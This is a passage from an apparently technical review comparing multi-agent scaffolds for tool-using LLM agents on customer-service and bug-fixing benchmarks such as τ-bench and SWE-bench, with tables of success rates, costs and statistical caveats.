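| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7%, 62.7% | 77.3%, 41.3% | 34.0%, 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7%, 55.3% | 80.0%, 25.3% | 91.3%, 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | | | 94.7%, 23.3% |

The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations. The exception was GPT-5 nano in the airline domain, where the difference was 2.7 points, small enough to count as a tie. The weighted average change was −28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −44 to −12. This average covers only 12 combinations because Qwen3.5-4B lacked results in the other two domains, which the main analysis required.

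The rule predicted correctly in 10 of the 12 combinations whose baseline was clearly above or below 45%, and all ten were above it. In the two below it, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in telecom, the rule predicted a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Always choosing the single agent would have been correct in all 12.

The next table counts the outcomes of all 1,950 conversations per system.

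| Outcome | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 1,362 | 768 |
| Changed records that should have stayed the same | 55 | 43 |
| Failed after running out of tokens | 0 | 666 |
| Failed to make a required change | 126 | 268 |
| Failed in another way | 407 | 205 |

Even if the small drop in wrongful changes isn't due to chance, it might not reflect better judgment, because an agent that runs out of tokens or never acts has fewer opportunities to change the wrong record.

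Conversations that exhausted the budget account for 74% of the team's average loss. For GPT-5 nano in retail and telecom, however, most of the loss came from conversations that the team finished. In telecom, for example, the team passed 120 customers to a human, while the single agent passed 79.

The largest losses, 81 and 71 points, came with the two strongest single agents in the table. This looks like capability saturation, but the way the budgets were set may have contributed. Gemini 3 Flash used so few tokens in telecom that its team received a budget of only 35,816, while GPT-5 nano's team received 300,128. Gemini's team ran out of tokens in 68% of its conversations, compared with 15% for GPT-5 nano's.

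### More tokens and a different customer

Yang and Shi removed the budget for the three combinations with a baseline near or below 45%, because a limit could have hidden a real benefit there. The last column compares median completion tokens per conversation.

| Model and domain | Change with the budget | Change without it | Tokens compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | −22.0 points | +0.7 points | 5.5 times |
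| GPT-5 nano, telecom | −13.3 points | −10.0 points | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | +2.7 points | +1.3 points | 2.7 times |

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the budget explains almost all of the loss, but the team needed more than five times as many tokens to catch up. For GPT-5 nano in telecom, more tokens made little difference. Yang and Shi didn't remove the budget for the stronger models, so it isn't clear how much of those models' much larger losses would remain without it.

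The team's only clear gain came when three airline combinations were repeated with a different simulated customer, GPT-4.1, which is the benchmark's default. For the two Gemini models, the team's losses stayed about the same. For GPT-5 nano, the single agent's success rate fell from 42.7% to 37.3% and the team's rose to 47.3%, which put the team 10 points ahead (confidence interval 1.3 to 19.3).

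That result fits the 45% rule, because the baseline was now below the threshold. But it is one comparison among many, and the difference between the two simulated customers could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the tie in the main experiment.

### Why gains seem to shrink as baselines rise

A chart of each team's gain against its single agent's success rate will usually slope downward, even if capability has no effect on the gain. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so bad luck that lowers the single agent's score also raises the apparent gain. Suppose a single agent and a team would each complete half of all possible tasks, and the team scores 50% in a test. The team appears to gain 10 points if the single agent scores 40% through bad luck, and to lose 10 if it scores 60% through good luck.

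Yang and Shi prove this as a lemma. Let β be the true slope, meaning how much the gain changes for each point of real capability. Let λ be the share of the variation in measured baselines that comes from real differences and not from chance. With enough data, the measured slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ)

If the standard deviation is 20 points for real differences and 10 points for chance, then λ is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. Even if β is zero, the measured slope is −0.2, so the gain appears to fall by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline. The formula assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. If chance raises or lowers both scores together on the same tasks, the bias is smaller.

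Chance variation of this size is realistic. If an agent's true success rate is 50 per cent, its score on 20 tasks, the number Kim and colleagues used to check their rule, has a standard error of about 11 points. Their check compared each gain with the baseline it was measured from, so luck alone would have produced some of the correct predictions.

To avoid the bias, Yang and Shi measured capability for each domain using the other two. GPT-5 nano's capability index for telecom, for example, is its average single-agent success in airline and retail. Luck in those domains doesn't affect the telecom gain, so the measured slope approaches λ′β, where λ′ is the corresponding share for the index. This method can make a real slope look flatter, but it can't produce a slope where none exists.

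The estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68. The data are therefore consistent with a steep decline, no decline or a rise. Yang and Shi had expected to detect a slope of −0.20, but the gains varied far more across combinations of model and domain than they had assumed in their calculations.

The index also changes how to interpret the two low baselines. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% in telecom but averaged 78.0% in the other domains, so its low score reflects the domain more than a weak model. The only index value below 45% was 37.7%, for GPT-5 nano in retail, where using the team lowered the score by 23 points. The experiment counts against the prediction that teams help below 45%, at least for this team, but it doesn't show whether teams become less useful as models improve.

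### An orchestrator that could not see the tools

The main flaw in the experiment is that only the database agent had the tool definitions. The orchestrator had to request changes to the records without being given the tools' exact names or the information they required.

As a result, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders for changes exactly as issued (680 of 2,744). Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance. The other orders fell into several groups:

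- 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent used the right one instead.
- 19% used the wrong names for a tool's arguments, which the database agent corrected.
- 41% led to a refusal or some other action, which the database agent reported back.
- The rest were mostly calls in which the database agent changed a value.

The database agent therefore rescued about a third of the orders, and the low figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of them failed. But every order that came back led to more planning, which used up the budget.

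Yang and Shi later gave the orchestrator the tool definitions without letting it call the tools. In 15 trial conversations, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as issued (72%). It refused two of the other five on policy grounds, which the definitions couldn't have prevented. Their plan called for fixing the flaw and rerunning the experiment, but they didn't rerun it. They report the results for the flawed team as originally built and label this a deviation from the plan.

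A team whose orchestrator knows the tools might do better, but the trial was too small to show by how much. The results are good evidence about the team tested, but much weaker for teams in general.

The limit of four lookups per order mattered less, although it often cut the database agent short. When Yang and Shi raised it to 25 for two combinations in telecom, the losses fell only from 22.0 to 21.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 80.7 to 77.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

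### Planning and reviewing in one context

Unlike the single agent, the team followed a routine of planning and checking and split the work among agents with separate contexts. To find out which of these differences caused the losses, Yang and Shi gave the routine to a single agent with the same budget as the team. It made two calls per turn. In the first, it saw the tool definitions, quoted the relevant policy rules and drafted its next action. In the second, it checked the draft against the rules and the conversation, revised it if necessary and acted.

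| Model and domain | Plain single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The agent that planned and reviewed did clearly better than the team in both telecom combinations and tied with it in airline, so the routine of planning and reviewing doesn't explain the team's losses in telecom. The cause was either the division of the work or the orchestrator's lack of tool definitions. The experiment can't separate the two, because the planning agent had the definitions.

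The routine didn't clearly help either. Each of the three differences from the plain agent could be due to chance, although the agent wrote about five times as many completion tokens with the routine. With GPT-5 nano in telecom, the agent ran out of tokens in 64 of 150 conversations, which accounts for its lower score.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the review step kept the draft in 779 of 1,807 turns and changed the tool in 419. Many of those drafts named tools that don't exist, even though the model could see the definitions. Much of the reviewing may therefore have gone into correcting mistakes that the plain agent had no chance to make, because it called its tools directly.

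This comparison is closer to the use of auxiliary agents than the team is, because one agent keeps the whole task. It suggests that adding a planning and review step to a model that already reasons at its highest setting may add cost without raising average success. It doesn't test a separate verifier that checks only changes to the records, like the one that made Kang and colleagues' agents more consistent. Yang and Shi also compared average success, so they could have missed a gain in consistency like the one IRMA produced with GPT-4o.

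## Choosing auxiliary agents from a model's own failures

Yang and Shi used the same planning and review routine for every model, whatever mistakes each model usually made. FAMA instead chooses auxiliary agents based on those mistakes. Saeidi and colleagues tested FAMA on four Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

### From failed attempts to a chosen set

For one model and one domain, such as airline, FAMA works like this:

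1. The base agent attempts every task without auxiliary agents. Saeidi and colleagues ran each task five times to study a model's errors.
2. A program keeps the trajectory of every attempt that failed.
3. Four analysts, which are separate calls to a judge model, read each failed trajectory. Each analyst looks for one category of error, using a list of typical causes, and gives a decision with reasons.
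4. An orchestrator reads the four analyses and the trajectory, and names the main cause or causes of the failure. Because it has the whole record, it can disregard a mistake from which the agent recovered.
5. A mitigation agent reads the named causes and a description of each available auxiliary agent, and recommends a small set.
6. The developers combine the recommendations into one set and run the tasks again with that set in place.

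In the failed attempt with the office chair and the pet bed, the policy analyst should point out that the agent tried to exchange items from an order that no longer had the status "delivered". Another analyst might add that the customer never got the exchange. The orchestrator would probably name the policy violation as the main cause, and the mitigation agent might then recommend the constraint extractor. If such errors were common in the model's retail attempts, the constraint extractor would run for every retail customer, including those with simple requests.

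In the experiments, FAMA used one set of components per model and domain, fixed before the second run, so it adapted to the model and domain but not to the task or the current step. Its formal algorithm instead returns a separate set for each failed task. Saeidi and colleagues don't say how often the mitigation agent must recommend a component for it to join the set.

FAMA also doesn't test combinations before choosing one, so it can't detect interference between components. Saeidi and colleagues found that part of a recommended set sometimes did as well as the whole set, or better.

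### Four categories of error

| Category | What goes wrong | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain policy violation | The agent breaks a rule | It skips a required step, acts before the conditions are met, or invents an argument for a tool |
| Incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs | The agent misreads a result that contains the right information | It miscounts items, copies the wrong price, or attributes a detail to the wrong record |
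| Contextual misinterpretation and hallucination | The agent misunderstands what the customer wants | It processes a return when the customer wants an exchange, or confuses two orders |
| Incomplete fulfillment or early stopping | The agent leaves part of the request undone | It handles one of several requests, gives up after an error, or gets the customer's approval and never acts |

These categories overlap. An invented order number counts as a policy violation, but it is also a hallucination. An agent that returns the wrong lamp may have misread the order or misunderstood the customer. The category matters because it could determine which auxiliary agent is added, such as a tool-output reformulator for a misread order or a memory module for a misunderstood customer.

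None of FAMA's categories covers mistakes by the simulated customer. Mishra and colleagues' study of GPT-4o, one source for those categories, had a separate category for customers who departed from their instructions. Without one, FAMA's judges probably classify some failures as the agent's when it didn't cause them.

On τ-bench, all four models had many failures from policy violations and misinterpretation. The main cause of failure was incomplete fulfillment in the telecom and telehealth domains of τ-trait, and misinterpretation on ACEBench. Saeidi and colleagues don't report how these error counts changed in the second run, so it isn't clear whether a list of rules reduced rule violations.

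### The chosen sets

In the table, "rules" means the constraint extractor, and the number after "memory" is how many of the customer's latest messages the module keeps.

| Model | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | τ-trait telehealth | τ-trait telecom | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Rules, memory (6) | Rules, memory (6) | Rules, memory (2) | Memory (6) | Planner, verifier |
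| Qwen3-14B | Rules, memory (2) | Memory (6) | Memory (2) | Rules, memory (2) | Planner, verifier |
| Qwen3-32B | Rules, memory (2) | Rules, memory (6) | Memory (6) | Memory (6) | Planner, verifier |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Rules, memory (4) | Rules, memory (2) | Memory (4) | Rules, memory (6) | Planner |

All 16 sets for τ-bench and τ-trait include memory, and 10 include the constraint extractor. None include the tool suggester or the tool-output reformulator.

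The planner and verifier appear only on ACEBench because Saeidi and colleagues offered them only there. ACEBench's default agent can call tools but can't write free text, so it can't reason in words before it acts. Misinterpretation was a major problem on both benchmarks, but the remedy was mostly memory and rules on τ-bench and planning and verification on ACEBench. The set of agents chosen therefore depends on the available components and the judge's opinion of them, as well as on the model's errors.

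Leaving the verifier out of the customer service tests may have avoided a drop in success. *CAST*, a later paper with the same first author, added a verifier to Qwen3-32B in the same four domains. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, average success fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

The sets of auxiliary agents don't change steadily with model size. The smallest and largest models use the constraint extractor in three of the four customer service domains, and the two models in between use it in two. The largest model needs fewer auxiliary agents than the rest only on ACEBench. The 72B model belongs to an older generation than the others, so any difference could come from its training.

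On τ-bench, FAMA's choices of components are so similar that a fixed scaffold with memory and a constraint extractor would have matched them in seven of eight cases. FAMA differs from IRMA mainly in leaving out the tool suggester and keeping fewer messages. A developer could make both changes once, for every model, without analyzing any failures. The main comparison doesn't include such a fixed pair, so it can't show how much choosing components for each model adds.

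### How many messages to keep

The mitigation agent recommends memory but does not specify its length. Saeidi and colleagues chose the length by comparing results for several values. They conclude that the best length depends on the domain and not on the model. It was six messages in retail, where conversations are longer, and two in airline.

Their chosen sets fit this only loosely. Three of the four models use six messages in retail, but only two use two messages in airline. The 72B model uses fewer messages in retail (two) than in airline (four). In telehealth, the four models use 2, 2, 6 and 4. Both the model and the domain may matter, or some lengths may have been chosen because their runs scored well by chance.

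### Results on τ-bench

Each cell gives average success, followed by the number of tasks (out of 50 in airline and 115 in retail) that the agent solved in all five runs. Saeidi and colleagues added the self-reflection baseline during peer review.

| Model and domain | ReAct | Function calling | Self-reflection | IRMA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, airline | 32.0%, 13 | 27.6%, 7 | 33.2%, 7 | 30.0%, 6 | 37.6%, 13 |
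| 14B, airline | 18.4%, 4 | 14.0%, 4 | 21.2%, 6 | 36.4%, 9 | 36.8%, 8 |
| 32B, airline | 30.4%, 7 | 17.6%, 5 | 25.2%, 4 | 24.4%, 4 | 26.8%, 9 |
| 72B, airline | 24.4%, 5 | 15.2%, 1 | 28.0%, 7 | 26.4%, 5 | 29.2%, 9 |
| 4B, retail | 17.2%, 10 | 24.9%, 10 | 31.3%, 12 | 28.9%, 11 | 34.6%, 16 |
| 14B, retail | 25.2%, 14 | 32.6%, 15 | 32.1%, 13 | 28.5%, 8 | 37.9%, 17 |
| 32B, retail | 38.0%, at least 14 | 35.0%, 13 | 26.7%, 9 | 26.9%, 8 | 40.5%, 14 |
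| 72B, retail | 43.5%, 24 | 19.7%, 5 | 42.9%, 21 | 38.8%, 22 | 44.2%, 31 |
| Consistently solved, of 660 | at least 91 | 60 | 79 | 73 | 117 |

FAMA had the highest average success in seven of the eight combinations and the most consistently solved tasks in five. Picking the best of the other four methods for each combination would give 101 consistently solved tasks, fewer than FAMA's 117.

The advertised gain of up to 25% on τ-bench comes from the 72B model in retail. It compares FAMA with function calling, which this model handled badly. Compared with ReAct, the gain in average success was only 0.7 points. Reliability changed more, with pass^5 rising from 20.9% to 27.0%. The published pass^k values also determine how many tasks each method solved a given number of times:

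| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 24 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 17 | 38 |
| FAMA | 31 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 38 |

Each method solved 77 tasks at least once and failed the other 38 every time. ReAct succeeded in 250 of 575 attempts and FAMA in 254. The auxiliary agents apparently made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without extending the range of tasks it could solve. But the difference of seven tasks is modest. If the 115 tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gain would run from about −5 to +17 points, although a task-by-task comparison could narrow it.

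With the 32B model on airline tasks, FAMA had a lower average success rate than ReAct (26.8% versus 30.4%) but a higher pass^5 (18% versus 14%). FAMA solved 23 tasks at least once and nine every time, while ReAct solved 27 at least once and seven every time. The two-task difference in tasks solved every time is weak evidence that FAMA is more reliable.

The 14B model is the exception in the comparison with IRMA. On airline tasks, FAMA succeeded in 92 of 250 attempts and IRMA in 91. IRMA was ahead from pass^2 onward, and it solved nine tasks in all five runs, while FAMA solved eight. For this model, IRMA's full static set of agents was about as good as the set FAMA chose.

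One of the published ReAct figures must be wrong. The FAMA paper reports a retail pass^5 of 10.0% for the 32B model, but its pass^3 and pass^4 figures imply that ReAct consistently solved at least 14 tasks, or 12.2%. FAMA also solved 14, so its apparent lead at pass^5 disappears. The ReAct baseline is also uncertain because *CAST* reports 33.0% average success for the same model, method and domain, while the FAMA paper reports 38.0%. This 5-point difference is twice FAMA's 2.5-point lead over the higher figure.

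FAMA did better than self-reflection on both measures in all eight combinations. Self-reflection raised average success above ReAct's in five of them, including an increase from 17.2% to 31.3% for the 4B model in retail, but it made the 32B model worse in both domains. The comparison is most informative for the 72B model, because FAMA's auxiliary agents run on that same model and FAMA therefore gets no help from a stronger one. With the 72B model, FAMA consistently solved 31 retail tasks and nine airline tasks, compared with 21 and seven for self-reflection.

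### Results on τ-trait and ACEBench

The 72B model showed the same pattern in τ-trait's telecom domain as in retail. Its average success was 51.1% with ReAct and 52.0% with FAMA, but the number of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from four to seven out of 18.

The other τ-trait results are more mixed. FAMA had the highest average success for three of the four models in telecom but only one in telehealth, where function calling did best with the 4B model and ReAct with the 14B and 72B models. Saeidi and colleagues say that FAMA beat IRMA at every k in both domains, but IRMA had the higher average with the 32B model in telecom, 40.0% against 37.8%.

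These figures also need some caution. The 4B model's telehealth pass^5 of 17% would mean 3.4 of 20 tasks, which is impossible. For the 32B model in telehealth, the FAMA paper reports average success of 45% for FAMA and 30% for IRMA, while *CAST* reports 30% for FAMA and 45% for IRMA.

Saeidi and colleagues used 30 ACEBench tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user. They added the auxiliary agents that FAMA selected to the benchmark's default agent and to a ReAct agent. The table gives the number of completed tasks.

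| Model | Default agent | ReAct | Default agent with FAMA | ReAct with FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 14B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 32B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 72B | 7 | 11 | 15 | 13 |

The largest claimed gain, 27%, is the 72B model's rise from 7 to 15 completed tasks. ReAct alone completed 11, so the planner added four. For the four models, the better version with FAMA completed three, one, two and four more tasks than the better version without it.

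ACEBench also scores how closely an agent follows the ideal sequence of tool calls. FAMA usually raised this score, but for the 14B model with ReAct it fell from 61.3% to 58.4% even though the agent completed one more task.

### What the extra agents cost

The table gives the average time and the average number of tokens written per task, which Saeidi and colleagues measured with the 32B model. It leaves out the tokens that the models read.

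| Domain and method | Base agent's tokens | Auxiliary agents' tokens | Total | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, ReAct | 1,149 | 0 | 1,149 | 60 |
| Airline, FAMA | 1,822 | 795 | 2,617 | 91 |
| Airline, IRMA | 1,694 | 1,817 | 3,511 | 150 |
| Airline, ReAct with reasoning | 5,730 | 0 | 5,730 | 221 |
| Retail, ReAct | 1,131 | 0 | 1,131 | 49 |
| Retail, FAMA | 1,715 | 725 | 2,440 | 57 |
| Retail, IRMA | 1,672 | 2,309 | 3,980 | 112 |
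| Retail, ReAct with reasoning | 4,623 | 0 | 4,623 | 190 |

The paper describes FAMA's overhead as about 30%, which is the auxiliary agents' share of all tokens written. The increase over plain ReAct was much larger. FAMA wrote 2.3 times as many tokens as ReAct on airline tasks and 2.2 times as many on retail tasks. Almost half of the increase came from the base agent, which wrote over 50% more tokens when it had auxiliary agents. On airline tasks, average success also fell, so FAMA wrote about 2.6 times as many tokens per successful attempt as ReAct.

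FAMA's auxiliary agents still produced less than half as much output as IRMA's, and FAMA finished retail tasks in about half the time. This was mainly because FAMA didn't run the tool suggester.

The table doesn't include the model calls needed to choose the auxiliary agents. With ReAct, the 32B model failed 174 of 250 airline attempts. Judging each failure takes six calls (four analysts, an orchestrator and a mitigation agent), so judging all of them would take 1,044. A company would need to do this only once per model and domain, and could then use the same agents for many customers.

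Tokens can also go to the model's own reasoning instead of to auxiliary agents. Saeidi and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main tests, arguing that long reasoning uses up the context and leads to worse tool use. *CAST* reports that on airline tasks the 32B model with reasoning averaged 43.0%, compared with 26.8% for FAMA without reasoning, although its pass^4 was slightly lower, at 16% against 18%. On retail tasks, FAMA did better on both measures.

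The context limit was also a smaller problem than that argument suggests. With reasoning on, none of the ReAct attempts exceeded it. After Saeidi and colleagues added FAMA's auxiliary agents, the 32B model exceeded it in 12 of 250 airline attempts and 20 of 575 retail attempts. These overruns seem to come from combining long reasoning with extra text.

None of these comparisons gives the baseline as much computation as FAMA. *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows one way to do this: its agent and the baseline make the same number of model calls. The agent adds a structured record of the task's state and, in three of the four domains, a policy check on proposed changes.

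### Where the help comes from

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ran the auxiliary agents for all four base models, writing the rules, plans and checks even for the 4B model. IRMA used the same 72B model, so its comparison with FAMA is fair in this respect. But ReAct and function calling had no help from a larger model, so part of FAMA's lead over them may come from the 72B model.

Saeidi and colleagues recommend small models because a company can run them cheaply on its own machines. A company that also has to run a 72B model loses some of this advantage and could use the larger model as the base agent instead. That would be better for retail tasks, where the 72B model with ReAct averaged 43.5% and the 4B model with FAMA averaged 34.6%. On airline tasks, the 4B model with FAMA did better, averaging 37.6% compared with 24.4% for the 72B model with ReAct.

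Six of the 16 customer service sets contain only the memory module, which needs no model, so help from a stronger model can't explain their results. Compared with ReAct, average success rose by 13 points for the 14B model in retail, 23 points for the 4B model in telecom and 13 points for the 32B model in telecom. In telehealth, the three changes were between −2 and +2 points. Compared with function calling, the three large gains shrink to between 2 and 6 points, so the format used in the second run matters. Still, repeating the customer's last few messages may explain much of FAMA's benefit.

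### Judging failures and testing on the same tasks

Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the failures, then repeated the analysis with GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges found mostly policy violations and misinterpretation, which led to the same recommendation of memory and the constraint extractor. The recommendation is therefore stable across two judges from the same company, but this doesn't show that the diagnoses are correct. Comparing them with human labels would be better evidence.

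*CAST* reports that when GPT-4.1 was prompted to check Qwen3-32B's actions one at a time, it flagged about two-thirds of the correct ones as faulty, which is a reason to be careful with prompted judges. FAMA's judges have an easier task because they read the whole trajectory of an attempt already known to have failed.

A more serious weakness is that Saeidi and colleagues appear to have diagnosed failures on the same tasks they used to measure the improvement, as they don't mention a separate set for diagnosis. They also compared memory lengths by their scores on τ-bench, so one length could score highest by chance or because it suited those particular tasks. For retail, τ-bench has a separate training set of 500 tasks, which *CAST* later used. A company would want the same separation, since it would choose auxiliary agents based on past conversations and use them with new customers.

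Gains of this kind can disappear on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly rewrites a scaffold to improve its score. The study used 45 command-line tasks for the rewriting, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The method produced gains on the tasks it was tuned on, but on the final test success changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points.

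Using separate tasks to choose a scaffold doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), choosing a scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks improved the final test score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other six. FAMA is less able to overfit to particular tasks than these methods, because it chooses from a handful of general components and doesn't rewrite them. Its choice of memory and rules may well work for new customers, but the gains would probably be somewhat smaller than those measured.

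On the airline tasks, none of the systems in the τ-bench table beat an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 tasks in every run) and 6% of its retail tasks at every k. FAMA's best airline result was an average of 37.6%, with 13 tasks solved consistently.

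An auxiliary agent could therefore raise the airline score just by making the base agent less likely to change anything. Saeidi and colleagues report only combined scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal, so their results don't show whether this happened. The retail results are better evidence that FAMA helps agents complete requests, because an agent that does nothing passes only about seven of the 115 retail tasks.

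## Adapting the scaffold per task, during a run or during training

FAMA chooses its auxiliary agents before the first customer request, so simple and difficult requests get the same help. Other methods choose later, when more information is available, or keep revising their choice. The table orders them by when they choose.

| Time of the choice | Information used | What decides | Result | Cost of deciding | Correction of a wrong choice |
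|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each task | The task description | A checklist or router | A workflow for that task | One or more model calls per task | Usually none until the task ends |
| At each step | The task and the work so far | An orchestrator or a simple rule | The next agent, or a stop | A decision at every step | A later step can call another agent |
| Before deployment, by search | Results on development tasks | The best validation score | A fixed scaffold, or a pool of them | Many complete attempts | Another round of search |
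| During training | The model's recent attempts | A teacher model and trial runs | Temporary help in the training prompts | Teacher calls and trial runs | The next update |

An adaptive scaffold can beat a plain agent simply because it has better parts. To show that adapting helps, researchers need to compare the adaptive scaffold on unseen tasks with the best fixed scaffold that the same search effort can find.

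### How much a perfect choice could add

Different scaffolds often solve different tasks with the same model. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds together fixed 184 software issues, while the best one fixed 147 and only 52 were fixed by all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4 would solve every task in CORE-Bench v1.1, a test of reproducing published research, if the best scaffold for each task were chosen with hindsight.

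Some of this potential gain is luck, because trying five scaffolds also means making five attempts. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld. Several variants of one scaffold together solved more tasks than the same number of repeated runs of the original, so extra attempts did not explain all of the gain. But a working system has to pick the right variant before it has the results.

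### iCAT-agent: a checklist for bug reports

Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, describe iCAT-agent, which fixes bugs reported on GitHub. It adapts through a single model call that reads the report and checks four things:

- whether it names the faulty file
- whether it names the faulty function
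- whether it describes how to fix the bug
- whether it gives enough information to reproduce the bug

If the report has all four, two agents start work at once. A patch editor changes the code, while a validator writes tests that reproduce the bug and runs them on each patch. If any of the four is missing, an explorer first searches the code and gives both agents a summary of the likely files and functions. One report about the plotting library Matplotlib named only the affected component. The explorer traced the bug to a single method, and iCAT-agent fixed it, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent did not.

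The rest of the scaffold is the same for every report. The patch editor receives the tests' pass or fail results but not their code, so it can't tailor a patch to them. The validator doesn't receive the patch editor's reasoning.

The checklist favors exploring because an unnecessary search does little harm. If the checker wrongly skips the explorer, the workflow doesn't call the explorer later, so the other two agents have to find the missing information themselves.

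The table gives the share of issues fixed and the average cost per issue. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python issues, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder ones in several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | iCAT-agent | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 79.4%, $0.08 | mini-SWE-agent: 75.8%, $0.07 |
| Verified, GPT-5-mini | 64.6%, $0.07 | mini-SWE-agent: 56.2%, $0.05 |
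| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2%, $1.27 | SWE-agent: 43.7%, cost unavailable |
| Pro, GPT-5.4 | 67.4%, $1.49 | mini-SWE-agent: 59.1%, cost unavailable |
| Pro, GPT-5.4 | 67.4%, $1.49 | Claude Code: 61.1%, $2.67 |

The largest gain, 18.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a SWE-agent result that apparently comes from a public leaderboard, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. The comparison with Claude Code is more closely matched, because Chen and colleagues gave it the same three roles but had a central orchestrator collect the agents' reports.

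### How much of iCAT-agent's gain comes from adapting?

Chen and colleagues tested the checklist by forcing the explorer to run on reports that would normally skip it. They took 60 such reports from each benchmark, 30 of which iCAT-agent had originally fixed. On Verified, with GPT-5-mini, the number fixed fell from 30 to 27 and the average cost rose from $0.053 to $0.062. On Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fixed stayed at 30 and the average cost rose from $1.054 to $1.303.

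The net loss of three fixes could easily be due to chance. Five issues went from fixed to unfixed and two went the other way, and rerunning the original system might have produced similar changes. The checklist therefore mainly saves money, and only on well-described issues. With MiniMax M2.5, the published success rates imply that about 36% of the issues in Verified are well described. If the share is similar for GPT-5-mini, always exploring would add about a third of a cent to an average cost of seven cents.

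So almost all of iCAT-agent's lead seems to come from fixed parts, such as the separate contexts, the independent tests and the code-search tools. The experiments don't show how much each part contributes. The explorer found about 88% of the files changed by the reference fixes on Verified and about 64% on Pro, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the system on vague reports without an explorer.

### An orchestrator that learns which agent to call

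A choice of agents made before the task can't take account of what happens during it. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained a central orchestrator to pick the next agent at every step, based on the task and the work so far. The agents' jobs include splitting up the task, criticizing an answer, revising it and searching the web. The orchestrator can also pick an agent that ends the process. If one agent makes a mistake, the orchestrator can call another to review it.

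The orchestrator learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward at the last step, T, is

R_T = r − λ × C_T

and at each earlier step t it is

R_t = γ × R_(t+1) − λ × C_t

Here r is the quality of the final answer (1 or 0 if it is simply right or wrong), and λ sets how much computation counts against it. The constant γ, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. The cost of a step is

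C_t = F × log(1 + t / m)

where F is the computation used and m is the maximum number of steps. The same computation costs more late in the process, which encourages the orchestrator to finish early.

The next table gives average scores on four benchmarks: difficult arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, small software projects and sentence writing. AFlow searches for one workflow and then uses it for every question.

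| Model running all the agents | AFlow | Orchestrator before training | Orchestrator after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |

An orchestrator that chose an agent at every step did worse than a fixed workflow until it was trained. Training also reduced tokens per task in almost every setting. With large models, the orchestrator learned to stop sooner, and with small ones it learned to pick agents that used fewer tokens.

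Some settings showed little or no gain. On the multiple-choice questions, the trained 405B system scored 76%, the same as the 405B model alone. When the agents ran on a mixture of small models, training raised the average only from 62.7% to 63.2%. The orchestrator started from a 70B model, so the system with 8B agents also relied on a much larger model.

### LAGO: keeping agents that worked

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO*, let the pool of agents change as the system works through a series of tasks:

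1. A meta-agent divides the task into parts.
2. For each part, it looks for a suitable agent in a library and writes a new one if it finds none. Each agent has a role, a set of tools, a stopping condition and a way to check its result.
3. The agent does its part, and the system checks the result.
4. A new agent joins the library if its result passes and it differs enough from the agents already there.
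5. The system periodically merges near-duplicates and removes agents that it rarely uses or that fail later checks.

On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, LAGO fixed 60.3%, compared with 57.3% for the Terminus 2 scaffold and 49.3% for mini-SWE-agent. (The 60.3% must be slightly off, since 90 tasks would be 60.0% and 91 would be 60.7%.) Each figure has an uncertainty of about 8 points, so LAGO's lead over Terminus 2 could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues didn't give the three systems equal context or computation, and earlier work reports 59.8% to 61.6% for the other two scaffolds with their usual context of 200,000 tokens.

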